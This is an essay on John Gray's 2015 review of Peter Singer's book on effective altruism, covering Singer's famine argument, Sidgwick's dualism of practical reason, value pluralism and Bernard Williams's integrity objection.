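# John Gray's critique of Peter Singer and effective altruism

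## Singer's book and Gray's review

In *The Most Good You Can Do*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argues for effective altruism, the idea of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with one's money and time, and the movement built on it. The British political philosopher John Gray reviewed the book in *How and How Not to Be Good* (2015), which ran in The New York Review of Books of 21 May. The review is hostile almost throughout. Gray thinks Singer never justifies the demand to do the most good, and that people who take it seriously cut themselves off from what gives their lives meaning. He also expected the movement to die out.

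Singer was then teaching at Princeton and the University of Melbourne. He had made his name with *Animal Liberation* (1975), an attack on "speciesism", the bias in favour of one's own species that he compares to racism. The new book grew out of lectures at Yale, and much of it consists of portraits of people who live by effective altruism. Marks, in *The Most Good You Can Do by Peter Singer* (2016), thought it remarkable that anecdotes fill most of a book about calculation. Gray takes much of the material for his criticism from those anecdotes.

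### The movement Singer describes

In the opening chapter, *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2015), Singer lists what effective altruists do. They live modestly and give away a large part of their income, often well over the traditional tenth. Some take the best-paid job they can get to give more, as Singer's former student Matt Wage did when he chose Wall Street over a place at Oxford. Some give a kidney to a stranger. They also work out which charities achieve the most and try to persuade others to join them.

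Effective altruists differ from other generous people in how they choose causes. Singer illustrates the difference with Miles Scott, a five-year-old who had been through three years of chemotherapy for leukaemia and wanted to be "Batkid". In 2013 the Make-A-Wish Foundation arranged for him to ride around San Francisco in a Batmobile, rescuing a damsel and capturing the Riddler before a crowd of twenty thousand. The foundation would not disclose the cost, but its average wish cost $7,500. Singer reckons that the same money, spent on bednets against malaria, would save the lives of at least three children. He admits that the story gives him a warm glow too. But Miles's parents would surely have chosen a cure over the day out, and so Singer argues that a donor who could either grant a wish or save several lives should save the lives.

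Comparisons like this need data, and Singer traces the movement partly to people who sought it. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo ran randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, as drug companies do with medicines. In 2006 two young hedge-fund employees, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, asked several charities what a donation would accomplish. They received glossy brochures, and one charity told them the information was confidential. The two founded GiveWell to evaluate charities themselves. It estimated that its rankings steered more than $17 million to its top choices in 2013.

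At Oxford, meanwhile, the philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income. MacAskill then co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The two organisations voted to name their shared parent body the Centre for Effective Altruism. These efforts were still small when Singer wrote. Giving What We Can had 644 members, though more than seventeen thousand people had signed an online pledge based on Singer's sliding scale, which sets a lower rate for average earners and a higher one for the rich.

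Singer defines "the most good" loosely. He writes that effective altruists agree a world with less suffering and more happiness is better, other things being equal, and that most would add longer lives. They count the suffering of animals and distant strangers. Most value justice, freedom and knowledge as means to better lives, though Singer allows that some may value them for their own sake.

Singer is also less strict about how much people must do than the title suggests. In the preface, which his charity The Life You Can Save has put online, he distinguishes a "minimally acceptable" ethical life, which requires using a substantial part of one's spare resources to do good, from a "fully ethical" one, which requires doing the most good one can. Very few effective altruists claim to live a fully ethical life. Gray is right that Singer makes doing the most good the full ethical standard, but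 Singer doesn't treat everyone who falls short of it as a moral failure.

### Utilitarianism and the 1972 argument

Singer's book draws on utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total good, counting everyone equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave the theory its classic form in Britain. It combines three separable claims: only consequences make acts right or wrong, benefits and harms to different individuals can be added up, and nobody's good counts more than anyone else's. Utilitarians disagree about what the good consists of.

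Singer is a utilitarian, but he does not define effective altruism as utilitarianism. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015), a lecture he gave at Oxford less than three weeks after Gray's review, he said the movement's values "tend to be consequentialist, but not strictly so". A consequentialist judges acts by their outcomes. Gray writes about effective altruism "as Singer understands it", and he mostly attacks Singer's moral theory.

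The book's best-known ancestor is an article Singer wrote in November 1971, when war, a cyclone and long-standing poverty had made at least nine million people in East Bengal destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, pointed out that Britain had sent less than £15 million while spending over £275 million on developing the supersonic airliner Concorde. His argument runs as follows:

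1. It is bad for people to suffer and die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money, and much of what they would give up is trivial by comparison.

So they ought to give, and it is wrong of them not to.

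The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Singer words carefully. A sacrifice counts as comparable if it means causing something equally bad, failing to promote an equally important good, or doing something "wrong in itself". Strict utilitarians don't think any act is wrong in itself, but Singer evidently wanted the argument to persuade readers who think some acts are.

Singer also offers a weaker premise: if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing *anything* morally significant, we ought to do it. In his illustration, one of the most famous in modern ethics, a man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. The man ought to wade in, because the child's death would be very bad and getting his clothes muddy is morally insignificant.

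Singer then argues that two differences between the pond and Bengal do not weaken the duty to help. The first is distance, which cannot matter in itself to anyone who accepts impartiality. Nor is it much of a practical obstacle, since relief workers on the spot can direct help to a refugee almost as well as a donor could help a neighbour. The second is that millions of others could also give, but a passer-by would still have to help the drowning child if other bystanders ignored it. Even if £5 from everybody would be enough, Singer argues, each person's obligation is limited to £5 only if everybody is actually going to give that much.

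What people usually call charity is therefore a duty, and how much they must give depends on the premise. The strong version requires people to give until they reach the point of marginal utility, where giving more would harm them as much as it would help the recipient. In 1971 that meant living very nearly like a Bengali refugee. The moderate version may require much less, since becoming that poor might itself be a significant harm. Singer thought the strong version was correct, but offered the moderate one to show that even a premise hardly anyone could deny would transform the way people live. He thought the consumer society would slow down under it and perhaps disappear.

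For decades few people took this as a practical instruction. In the Oxford lecture, Singer said that the psychologist Joshua Greene recalled a Harvard professor presenting the article as a puzzle in which the argument was clearly wrong and the interesting part was finding the mistake.

Singer did not live up to this standard either, and says so in the book. He and his wife were giving away about 10 percent of a modest income when he wrote the article. By 2015 they were giving about a third and aiming for half, which he concedes "still isn't anywhere near the point of marginal utility". In *I'm Peter Singer (Australian moral philosopher)*, an online question session about the new book, he was asked why effective altruists wear anything better than sackcloth. He replied that in theory they ought to wear it, but that there would then be very few effective altruists. He was answering as a utilitarian,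 who advocates whatever standard produces the best results, even if it falls below what the theory demands. His answer doesn't change what the theory has demanded since 1972, and Gray is entitled to hold him to that.

But Gray quotes only the article's conclusion and the marginal-utility test, as the book restates them, and mentions neither the pond nor the moderate premise. The omission matters because the moderate argument does not assume that people must maximise anything, so a reader could accept every objection Gray raises to doing the *most* good and still owe a great deal of money to famine relief.

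### Which utilitarian?

Gray's account of Singer was out of date on one point. Gray writes that some utilitarians have taken the fundamental good to be the satisfaction of preferences, which he calls "Singer's view", while others have taken it to be pleasure or happiness. By 2015 Singer had moved from the first position, preference utilitarianism, to the second, hedonistic utilitarianism.

Singer made the change while writing *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), a study of Sidgwick, with the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. In *Twenty Questions*, an interview with the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, he recalls that he began the work as a preference utilitarian who already had doubts. De Lazari-Radek's criticisms of that view and her reply to Robert Nozick's "experience machine" persuaded him to give it up. Nozick imagined a device that could supply any experiences one liked,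 and took people's reluctance to plug in as evidence that they care about more than how life feels from the inside, which had seemed a serious problem for hedonists.

The book states its conclusion with some caution. In a review of *The Point of View of the Universe*, Schultz quotes the key sentence: if no satisfactory desire theory exists, the most plausible alternative is Sidgwick's view that only desirable states of consciousness are good in themselves. Singer was similarly guarded in the 2015 question session, where he said that preference utilitarianism had the "bigger problems". Still, he was clearly moving toward hedonism, and when he and de Lazari-Radek answered their critics in 2016, they called the reply *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*. Gray cites the 2014 book in a footnote, so he could have noticed this move.

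The slip barely weakens Gray's case, because he objects to the claim that people must maximise the good impartially, and that claim doesn't depend on what the good is. Singer and de Lazari-Radek also treat the two questions separately. According to a chapter abstract in the *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe*, the principle of universal benevolence tells us to maximise the good "but does not tell us what this good is". The change also has little effect on Singer's practical advice. He said in the question session that he wasn't sure it made any difference to charitable giving.

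If anything, Singer's actual view would have been an easier target for Gray than the one he described, because Gray believes that human goods are many and do not reduce to one. A preference utilitarian can count a person's wish that a cathedral survive, or that a promise to a dead friend be kept, as mattering directly, while for a hedonist such things matter only through the experiences they bring about. In the same interview, Singer also rejects Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures and sides with Bentham, who held that poetry is better than a parlour game only if it yields more pleasure in the long run.

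### What Gray brings to the book

Gray had argued for years against the kind of hope Singer's book expresses. According to Prospect's *John Gray's challenge to liberals* (2023), his recurring theme is that modern secular people have kept the religious idea of providence, but trust reason, science or humanity instead of God to bring history to a good end. Gray holds that there is "no arc of history, short or long". In *Straw Dogs* (2002) he mocked the belief that the human species can master its destiny, observing that nobody says this of whales or gorillas and that saying it of humans is a matter of faith rather than science.

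Gray takes a similar view in his political thought. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he distinguished liberals who seek a rational consensus on the best way to live from those who would settle for terms on which people with different values can coexist. He favours the second kind.

Singer's book was poorly suited to such a reader. In the preface Singer says that the movement offers "grounds for optimism about our future" and shows that people can expand their moral horizons through reason. His 2014 book with de Lazari-Radek ends with similar optimism, drawing on Steven Pinker's argument that reason has helped make humanity less violent over the centuries. Gray is a regular critic of Pinker. This difference in outlook helps explain why Gray so readily compares effective altruism to a religion, but it doesn't settle whether he is right about the movement, since a movement can resemble a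 religion and still give sound advice about malaria.

### The course of the review

Gray first criticizes Singer for treating a choice between funding a museum wing and curing blindness as a calculation with an objectively correct result. He likens this to the positivism of Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century French philosopher who wanted ethics to become part of science. Gray argues that ordinary ethical reasoning balances different goods against one another, and that sometimes there is no single right answer.

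Gray then asks why a rational person should maximise the good at all. Singer relies on Sidgwick to answer this, but Gray objects that Sidgwick found self-interest just as rational as concern for everyone and never managed to reconcile the two.

Gray argues that someone who refuses to take part in an atrocity, even to prevent a worse one, has made no error of reasoning, and that parents who put their own children first are not falling short of a higher ideal. He adopts the English philosopher Bernard Williams's complaint that pursuing the general good alienates people from their own convictions. He closes by predicting that effective altruism will fade as the church Comte founded did.

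Just before the prediction, Gray concedes that some good may come of the movement, and that Singer is right that current moral thinking pays too little attention to certain kinds of suffering, such as that of animals in factory farms. He spends only one sentence on this, but it is a larger admission than he makes it sound. Through most of the essay he defends people's existing moral understandings against a theory that would overrule them. Here he accepts that those understandings have missed something serious, and that a utilitarian noticed it. He could reasonably reply that ordinary morality already condemns cruelty and only needs to apply that condemnation more widely, without a theory of the greatest good. But that reply would also mean that he cannot defeat Singer simply by pointing out that most people disagree with him.

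## Whether the good can be measured and must be maximised

Gray rejects two claims that Singer's ideal depends on: that the question "What is the best cause?" has an objective answer, and that reason requires people to do the most good. The claims are independent. Someone could rank every charity from best to worst and still see no reason to give to the top one.

### The museum and the blind

Singer was answering Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a large American organisation that advises donors. It had said on its website that there was obviously no objective answer to which cause a donor should support. Singer thought this was far from obvious, and he picked an example meant to be easy.

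A donor has $100,000 to give. An art museum wants $50 million for a new wing, which a million people a year will enjoy over its expected life of fifty years. The donor would pay one five-hundredth of the cost and could claim credit for the same share of the fifty million visits, or 100,000. The same money could instead prevent or cure trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds people in poor countries. At $100 a person, the donation would spare 1,000 people about fifteen years of blindness each.

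Gray repeats these sums in The New York Review of Books and writes that, having done them, Singer finds it "incontrovertible" that curing the blind is better. But the sums show only that sparing one person blindness costs as much as 100 museum visits. The trachoma gift would spare 1,000 people fifteen years of blindness, and the museum gift would let 100,000 people see the new wing. The trachoma gift therefore does more good if sparing one person those years of blindness is worth more than 100 times as much as one person's seeing the wing. Cost figures can't settle whether it is. Anyone who knew the example only from Gray's account could fairly conclude that Singer had mistaken a price for a judgement of value.

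Singer fills the gap with a thought experiment that Gray leaves out. It appears in the transcript of a talk, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Good Philanthropy, Bad Philanthropy, and Their Role in International Development* (2013). An evil demon blinds one in every hundred visitors to the museum's new wing for fifteen years. Singer certainly wouldn't go in. He wouldn't go at odds of one in a thousand either, and thinks the odds would have to "get into the millions" before he considered it seriously. Anyone who refuses the one-in-a-hundred gamble values the visit at less than a hundredth of fifteen years' sight, which is the missing inequality. Refusing at one in a thousand implies that the trachoma gift does at least ten times as much good as the museum gift.

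Singer admits in *The Most Good You Can Do* that many people seem to be irrational about small risks of very bad things, so he adds a version of the example without chance. He divides 15 years of blindness, or 5,475 days, among 100 visits, which comes to 54.75 days each. The museum is the better choice only for someone who would accept nearly 55 days of blindness to see the new wing.

These tests show that people can compare the two goods, and that almost everyone would rank the same one far above the other. This refutes the claim that nobody can compare charities that serve different causes. But the tests involve weighing a benefit against a risk within one person's life, whereas the donor has to weigh benefits to some people against harm to others. Some philosophers refuse to add up benefits across people.

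Here, though, they would reach Singer's conclusion even faster. Singer cites Thomas Scanlon of Harvard, who imagines a technician in severe pain in the transmitter room of a television station during a football match. Nobody can stop the pain without interrupting the broadcast, which has an hour to run. Scanlon thinks we should help him even if a billion fans are watching, because their small pleasures cannot add up to a reason to leave him in agony. On a view like that, we can judge that blindness outweighs museum visits without adding up the benefits.

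A more serious limitation is that both tests measure only what the wing is worth to a visitor. A donor might care that the paintings survive, or that the city has a great collection, regardless of how much anyone enjoys a visit. Singer agrees that art has value, and says that giving to museums would be fine if everyone had enough to eat, basic health care and a place at school. But he describes art's value in terms of the people who make it or look at it.

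### Goods without a common scale

Gray's objection draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct goods, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. Pluralists often add that some goods are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common scale of measurement. People can sometimes still rank such goods. Someone can be certain that they shouldn't betray a friend for a better seat on a train without having a unit that measures both loyalty and comfort. A pluralist can therefore hold that sight matters more than a better museum visit, and even that this is objectively true.

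Gray's wording allows this. He never uses the word "incommensurable" in the review. He writes that moral reasoning balances a variety of goods, and that "in some cases there may be no single right answer". He doesn't say that the museum is one of those cases, and it would be a poor example of one.

A better example might be a donor who can either pay the last fluent speakers of a language to teach it to their grandchildren or relieve moderate back pain in 200 elderly people for the rest of their lives. Both programmes are certain to work, and without the money the language will die out. The demon is little help here, because people don't consume a language in portions, as they would a treat, and many who would regret its loss don't speak it.

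The donor may think it over and still be unable to say that either option is better. If the two were exactly equal, adding five patients, for a total of 205, should make that option better. Many people would still be unable to say which was better. In that case, neither of the original options was better and they weren't equal either, which is what one would expect of goods that share no scale.

A hedonist like Singer would add up the experiences each option brings about. That would give an answer, but only by assuming that a language matters solely through those experiences. Singer faces the same dispute when he asks whether nature has value beyond the experiences of sentient beings, as many defenders of wilderness believe. Gray's point has force here because Singer's ranking of causes can be no more objective than his account of what is good.

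The example still doesn't prove Gray right. One option may be better even if the donor can't tell which, and Gray gives no argument against that possibility. Cases like this also stop being hard when the numbers change enough. Few pluralists would still hesitate if the money would treat 200,000 patients instead of 200, and effective altruists mostly look for very large differences.

### Uncertain effects

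Singer acknowledges that some comparisons are much harder than the museum case. His example in the 2013 talk was choosing between preventing blindness and mitigating climate change, where a lot depends on the donor's chances of making an impact. That choice is hard because donors don't know all the facts, but Gray's objection would still apply if they did.

The economists who criticised Singer in 2015 were mainly worried about facts. Boston Review's forum *The logic of effective altruism* (2015) opened with an essay by Singer on 1 July, less than six weeks after Gray's review. Singer repeated that New York's art museums would have done more good by spending their renovation money on restoring sight, though he wasn't suggesting they should have, since they were set up for a different purpose. Angus Deaton replied that evidence about how much good particular aid programmes do is nearly always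 in dispute. He, Daron Acemoglu and others also suggested that effective altruists were likely to neglect large political and economic reforms, which might treat the causes of poverty.

Singer answered in Boston Review that better studies would help with the disputed evidence. He conceded that randomised trials cannot assess large reforms, but said effective altruists would estimate the chance of success and support a reform if its expected value was higher. (Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up.) He argued that evidence for a better strategy could never refute effective altruism, because effective altruists would adopt that strategy. Kuhn calls this a rhetorical move and names his post, *The Slippery Utilitarian*, after it. Singer's reply protects the idea of effective altruism, but it leaves open whether the movement's recommendations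 are good.

It also doesn't help Singer against Gray. Calculating an expected value means multiplying probabilities by values and adding the results, which requires the common scale whose existence Gray doubts. Singer himself had noted in his Oxford lecture that June that "doing the most good" implies an ability to compare different possible improvements.

Catherine Tumber, the contributor closest to Gray, objected to effective altruists' insistence on quantifying the good they do. Singer replied that she must then be willing to support a charity that prevents blindness in a few people when another could prevent it in many more for the same money. This is a good reply to someone who refuses to count at all, but it doesn't answer Gray's critique, because he can agree that curing more blind people is better than curing fewer.

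### Lim's use of Gray

The philosopher Chong-Ming Lim uses a version of this objection to challenge the movement's criticism of other donors. Lim's paper, *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, cites Gray's review only once, for the complaint that effective altruism neglects much of what is morally valuable in human life. Lim treats this as a complaint about "thick" effective altruism, the philosopher Iason Gabriel's term for the version that judges outcomes by human and animal welfare. Defenders usually respond that effective altruism is "thin", meaning that people should do the most good on the best evidence but are free to decide what the good is.

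Lim accepts the response and applies it to donations for guide dogs. Singer and other effective altruists criticise these donations because a guide dog costs $40,000 to $50,000, while $20 to $100 could prevent a case of trachoma. But the donor may want a society that includes its blind members, which is a different aim from reducing blindness wherever it occurs. If effective altruism really is open to different values, its supporters can say only that the trachoma charity is better *at promoting well-being*, and the donor can agree with that and keep paying for guide dogs.

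Singer has tried to show that such aims can be measured on the same scale. Melissa Berman, who ran Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, answered his museum example with a list of causes that included feeding the starving, protecting women from rape and keeping glaciers frozen. She argued that a sound assessment can compare only programmes with similar objectives. Singer replied with the quality-adjusted life year, which equals one year of life in good health. Lim objects that this measure suits health programmes but not glaciers or housing. Lim also objects that Singer merely asserts that all the charities share the goal of improving poor people's well-being.

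Even within health, the unit of measurement is disputable. Singer himself says it is easy to find reasons to reject the standard weight for a year of blindness, because healthy people may misjudge what being blind is like and people who have adapted to it may have forgotten how much better sight was.

Lim's argument assumes less than Gray's, which makes it stronger. It requires only that donors may reasonably care about different things, which effective altruists say they accept. Lim says explicitly that the argument does not assume different values are incomparable. Effective altruists can still criticise a donor who could achieve more inclusion by giving the same money elsewhere, but they can't call a donor misguided merely for valuing inclusion.

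### Sidgwick's two principles

Singer's claim that reason requires doing the most good goes back to Sidgwick, and Singer adopted it fairly late in his career. Singer (2025) recalls in a foreword to a special issue of *Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)* that he used to follow R. M. Hare, who thought that moral judgements are prescriptions one must be willing to apply to everyone. Singer came to accept that ethics is objective while working with de Lazari-Radek on their 2014 book about Sidgwick.

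Sidgwick thought that some moral principles are self-evident on careful reflection. One is that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Another is that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, not only at some part of it. From these he derived a maxim of benevolence: each person must give anyone else's good as much weight as their own, unless it is smaller, less certain or harder to bring about. Singer quotes all this in *The Most Good You Can Do* and comments that the maxim is the kind of principle that would lead people to act as effective altruists do.

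But Sidgwick found egoism, the principle that each person should aim at their own greatest good, equally self-evident. It can conflict with impartial benevolence. For example, if you could save either yourself or a stranger who would live longer after a shipwreck, benevolence would require you to save the stranger, but egoism would require you to save yourself. Sidgwick called this problem the dualism of practical reason and admitted that it left "an ultimate and fundamental contradiction" in our ideas of reasonable conduct. A just God could remove the conflict by rewarding the benevolent, but Sidgwick saw no rational basis for believing in one. According to Gray, Sidgwick spent decades on psychical research partly in the hope that evidence of life after death would resolve the conflict.

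Gray accuses Singer of quoting the principle that suits him without telling readers that Sidgwick thought it irreconcilable with another. He calls this "question-begging and disingenuous". The charge of question-begging is fair. A reader who asks why she should aim at everyone's good instead of her own is asking for a reason to accept the principle, so quoting it doesn't answer her.

The charge of bad faith is much weaker, because Singer had discussed the dualism at length elsewhere. The 2014 book also acknowledges Sidgwick's failure to defeat egoism, as Schultz notes in his review. Gray quotes the acknowledgement in a footnote, but he complains that the book doesn't connect that failure to the psychical research, and he doesn't mention the solution it proposes.

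Gray also objects that the universe has no point of view unless there is a God to have one. This objection takes Sidgwick's phrase too literally. A judge can consider how a dispute looks to someone with no stake in it without believing that such a person exists. It is harder to explain why anyone should let that standpoint overrule their own, and any explanation has to respond to the egoist.

### An evolutionary answer to the egoist

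De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, conclude that the dualism "can be resolved in favor of impartiality", and they included a revised version of the argument in their 2014 book. They were responding to the philosopher Sharon Street, who had argued that evolution shaped our moral beliefs without regard to whether they were true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this for some beliefs and not for others:

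1. Evolution explains why people find it obvious that they should favour themselves and their kin, since those who do so usually leave more descendants.
2. People would find this obvious whether or not it was true, so its seeming obvious is poor evidence for it.
3. Evolution doesn't explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, since acting on that belief usually reduces one's chances of leaving descendants.
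4. Evolution did favour a general ability to reason, which lets people grasp some truths that are of no use for survival.

So impartial benevolence can still count as something people know by reason, while egoism loses its claim to be self-evident.

The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp has long doubted that evolution separates the two principles so neatly. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which reuses Singer and de Lazari-Radek's title, Crisp (2025) points out that evolution would favour concern for oneself *and* one's relatives, not pure egoism, so egoism can resist the argument at least as well as benevolence can. Singer and de Lazari-Radek had already granted in 2016 that egoism doesn't match what evolution selects for. They replied that looking after oneself normally helps one's genes to survive, whereas making sacrifices for strangers normally doesn't.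 That seems right, but it makes the difference between the principles one of degree.

Guy Kahane raises a worse problem in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). He observes that if evolution explains any belief about value, it explains the belief that pain is bad, since creatures that enjoyed injury would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, it discredits this one too, and impartial benevolence would require people to promote everyone's good without any idea of what that is. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, but parents can claim with equal confidence that reason confirms their special duties to their children. The dilemma is especially awkward for Singer because his hedonism depends on the badness of suffering.

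Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would not show that people must *maximise* the good. Kahane notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves admit that other fully impartial views may survive it equally well. One such view might put the worst-off first, even if this reduced the total good. By 2016 de Lazari-Radek and Singer were calling their case against egoism "persuasive but not decisive".

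Crisp now has doubts about egoism for a different reason. It depends on the idea of a self that persists through time, which he finds less secure than he used to. He also thinks there is undeniably a reason to produce the greatest happiness, *other things being equal*. But that qualification allows rights, desert or loyalty to friends to outweigh the reason in particular cases, so his principle is much weaker than Singer's.

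Gray doesn't mention the evolutionary argument. His conclusion that Singer has not shown that reason requires maximising still stands, but mainly because of other philosophers' objections.

### Whether the dualism helps Gray

If Sidgwick's dualism stands, Gray can use it against the charge that people who don't maximise the general good are irrational. But it gives much less support to the morality he wants to defend, in which parents may put their children first and people may refuse to do certain things whatever the consequences. Neither of Sidgwick's principles justifies such conduct, and egoism also tells people to maximise a good, their own. Sidgwick even denied that parents self-evidently owe more to their own children than to other people whose happiness depends on them just as much.

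An egoist could also put Gray's question to him, asking why anyone should honour an obligation when breaking it would benefit them. If a moral view must answer this before anyone has reason to accept it, ordinary morality faces as serious a problem as utilitarianism does.

Gray would do better with a view that Crisp and Derek Parfit describe. They point out that Sidgwick overlooked the possibility that reasons of self-interest and benevolence both carry some weight, and that neither always outweighs the other. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reject this view, though they concede that at least one version of it would do morality little harm. The view could easily include further reasons that come from parenthood or friendship, and parents who favoured their own children would then be making no mistake.

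But the suffering of strangers would still carry weight, perhaps a great deal for a rich person who could relieve much of it cheaply. The case for giving also does not require a proof that benevolence is rational. As Jeff McMahan argues in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, Singer's positive arguments do not depend on any moral theory, and his 1972 article starts from the ordinary conviction that suffering and death from hunger are bad.

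## Personal integrity, ordinary attachments and common moral belief

Gray also objects to what Singer's ideal does to the people who accept it. He takes this objection from Bernard Williams, whose 1970s attacks on utilitarianism are still among the best known.

### Williams's objection

In one of Williams's examples, George is an out-of-work chemist with a young family. A friend can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George thinks are wrong. If he turns it down, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only outcomes matter, George should take the job, and his opposition to the weapons counts only as a source of distress to be weighed against the benefits. Williams objected that a man acts from his convictions, and that treating them as just another factor to weigh alienates him from his own actions. He called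 this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the unity between a person's actions and the projects and convictions that make their life their own.

Williams didn't think that integrity always outweighs other considerations. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives only by shooting a twentieth himself. Williams thought Jim probably should, but he objected that utilitarians find such cases obvious.

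In The New York Review of Books, Gray applies this to anyone who makes universal benevolence an overriding goal. Such a person's projects and attachments have value only to the extent that they contribute to the general good. Gray thinks that for many of us a world run on those terms "would be hardly worth living in".

Singer had anticipated the objection. The columnist David Brooks had already warned that people who take a lucrative job in order to give risk "turning yourself into a means rather than an end". Singer answers that effective altruists live by their values more than most people do, because their core conviction is that they ought to do the most good they can. In his Oxford lecture, he said that some of them are close to being "living refutations" of Williams, and that doing the most good "is itself a project". The lecture doesn't mention Gray, and Singer seems never to have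 answered him by name.

Gray's review already contains a reply. Singer praises effective altruists for detaching themselves from personal considerations, and Gray says this detachment is itself the alienation. Whether or not they feel fulfilled, they must see their lives as means to the greatest good.

Singer is more convincing than Gray about people like Matt Wage, who left philosophy for Wall Street and gives away half his income. If integrity means acting on one's own deepest convictions, Wage has it. Gray could deny this only by claiming that impartial benevolence can't be anyone's deepest conviction, which would be an odd position for a value pluralist like him.

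But the answer works only for people who already have the conviction. Singer suggests in *The Most Good You Can Do* that it may be significant that many effective altruists chose their goal young, before they were "too deeply embedded in more particular projects" or in attachments to people with other values. Someone who has played in a string quartet for thirty years is in a different position, as is a widower who gives to breast cancer research because the disease killed his wife. Singer includes the widower's reason in a list of grounds for giving that effective altruists would consider misguided.

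Doing the most good is also an unusual project because it commits a person to nothing in particular. A doctor who adopts it should leave her patients as soon as she could pay for two more doctors by working in finance. She may leave wholeheartedly, but her attachment to those patients was always conditional, so Gray's remark about means is partly right.

The people in the book also don't refute Williams's claim that nobody can step *completely* outside themselves to evaluate their own life. The philosopher Anthony Skelton (2016) points out in *The ethical principles of effective altruism* that Singer concedes their detachment isn't "total".

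In his review of Peter Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*, the philosopher Ian Ravenscroft asks why his own projects and integrity should be so much more valuable than a starving person's. Williams said that people can't treat their own projects as merely one set among billions, not that their projects are more valuable than other people's. Still, anyone who thinks projects make life worth living should be troubled that extreme poverty leaves people so little room for them.

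### Ice cream, children and kidneys

Gray is scornful of Julia Wise, who saw every dollar she spent as taken from someone who needed it more. In shops, she would ask herself whether she needed ice cream as much as a poor woman needed to get her child vaccinated. This made shopping "a maddening experience", so she and her husband, Jeff Kaufman, decided how much to give and budgeted the rest. Singer (2015) notes in *Peter Singer's Most Good You Can Do*, a short piece about the book, that they gave away a third of their income even when they were living on $40,000 a year.

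Gray tells this story accurately, then cites "obsessing about the moral iniquity of ice cream" as a sign of a deformed life. But the story is about how she stopped obsessing. Once she had a budget, she could buy ice cream because she liked it.

Her decision about children helps Gray more. Wise badly wanted to be a parent but had thought it would be immoral. She changed her mind because she thought she would be "of more use to the world" with parenthood to look forward to than as "a broken-down altruist". Singer adds that effective altruists can reasonably hope their children will do more good than harm. Both arguments justify having a child by its usefulness, a reason few parents would want to give the child, and both would fail if she turned out to be just as useful without one.

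Skelton thinks Singer's theory misdescribes such people. One altruist in the book was learning a language, practising the guitar and translating Plato's *Cratylus* in a way that kept the puns. Another plays soccer and goes cycling most weekends. Singer hasn't shown that these activities produce the most good possible, and Skelton concludes that the altruists simply give their own interests some extra weight. They also accept a demanding duty to help, but only up to the point where it would compromise what makes their lives satisfying or meaningful.

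This seems a more natural account of Wise's life than the one she gives herself. It also answers Williams, since people can limit their own projects for the sake of others without stepping outside those projects altogether. But it defends effective altruists against Gray's charge by giving up the principle Singer offers them. Singer argued against Skelton's position in a 2016 response to commentators on the book.

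Gray's other examples involve kidneys. He writes of "having a body part removed" in order to "bite the utilitarian bullet", a phrase from an email to Singer by Chris Croy, a community college student in Missouri. As Singer told the story at Oxford, Croy's class was reading a reply to Singer by John Arthur, who thought it clear that people needn't always give up an eye or a kidney when that would do more good. A classmate said that people need both kidneys. Croy knew this was wrong, read everything he could find on donation, and gave a kidney to a stranger, starting a chain through which four people received kidneys. Gray makes it sound as though Croy had the operation for the sake of a theory, and doesn't mention the four patients.

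Zell Kravinsky had given away almost all of a $45 million property fortune when he decided to donate a kidney too. The risk of dying from the operation was one in 4,000, and he reasoned that refusing would mean valuing his life at 4,000 times a stranger's.

The calculation is right if the transplant is certain to save someone who would otherwise die and the donor's only burden is the risk of death. If the transplant had an even chance of saving them, the ratio would be 2,000. It falls further if the donor counts the pain and the weeks of recovery. Even with perfect figures, it only measures how partial a refusal is and doesn't show that partiality is wrong, so Gray could accept the calculation and still refuse to donate.

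Gray would still have to say how much partiality is reasonable. Even someone who thinks she may value her own life as much as a hundred strangers' lives would have a strong reason to donate a kidney, and most people would hesitate to openly claim more than that. Singer doesn't press the point on his readers. He writes that he still has two kidneys and that giving one to a stranger takes altruism "to a very high level".

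### Loving your own children

Gray writes that parents who put their own children before strangers in poverty are "honoring the ethical understandings that shape their lives". He claims that Singer's effective altruists must regard any weight they give to personal considerations as a moral lapse and a failure of rationality.

Many utilitarians would answer with a split-level theory like the one R. M. Hare developed. On this view, people use utilitarian reasoning to work out which habits and motives are best to have, then mostly live by them without calculating. A father who weighed his daughter's fever against the needs of every other child would be a bad father, and a world full of such fathers would be less happy. Utilitarians therefore have good reason to want parents to love their children in the ordinary way.

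Gray isn't satisfied with this because, he says, it still treats love as an allowance for human frailty, which "purely rational beings" wouldn't need. This is unfair as a point about rationality. Children do badly without someone devoted to them in particular, however rational their parents are. A parent who has the best motives for a parent to have isn't making a mistake.

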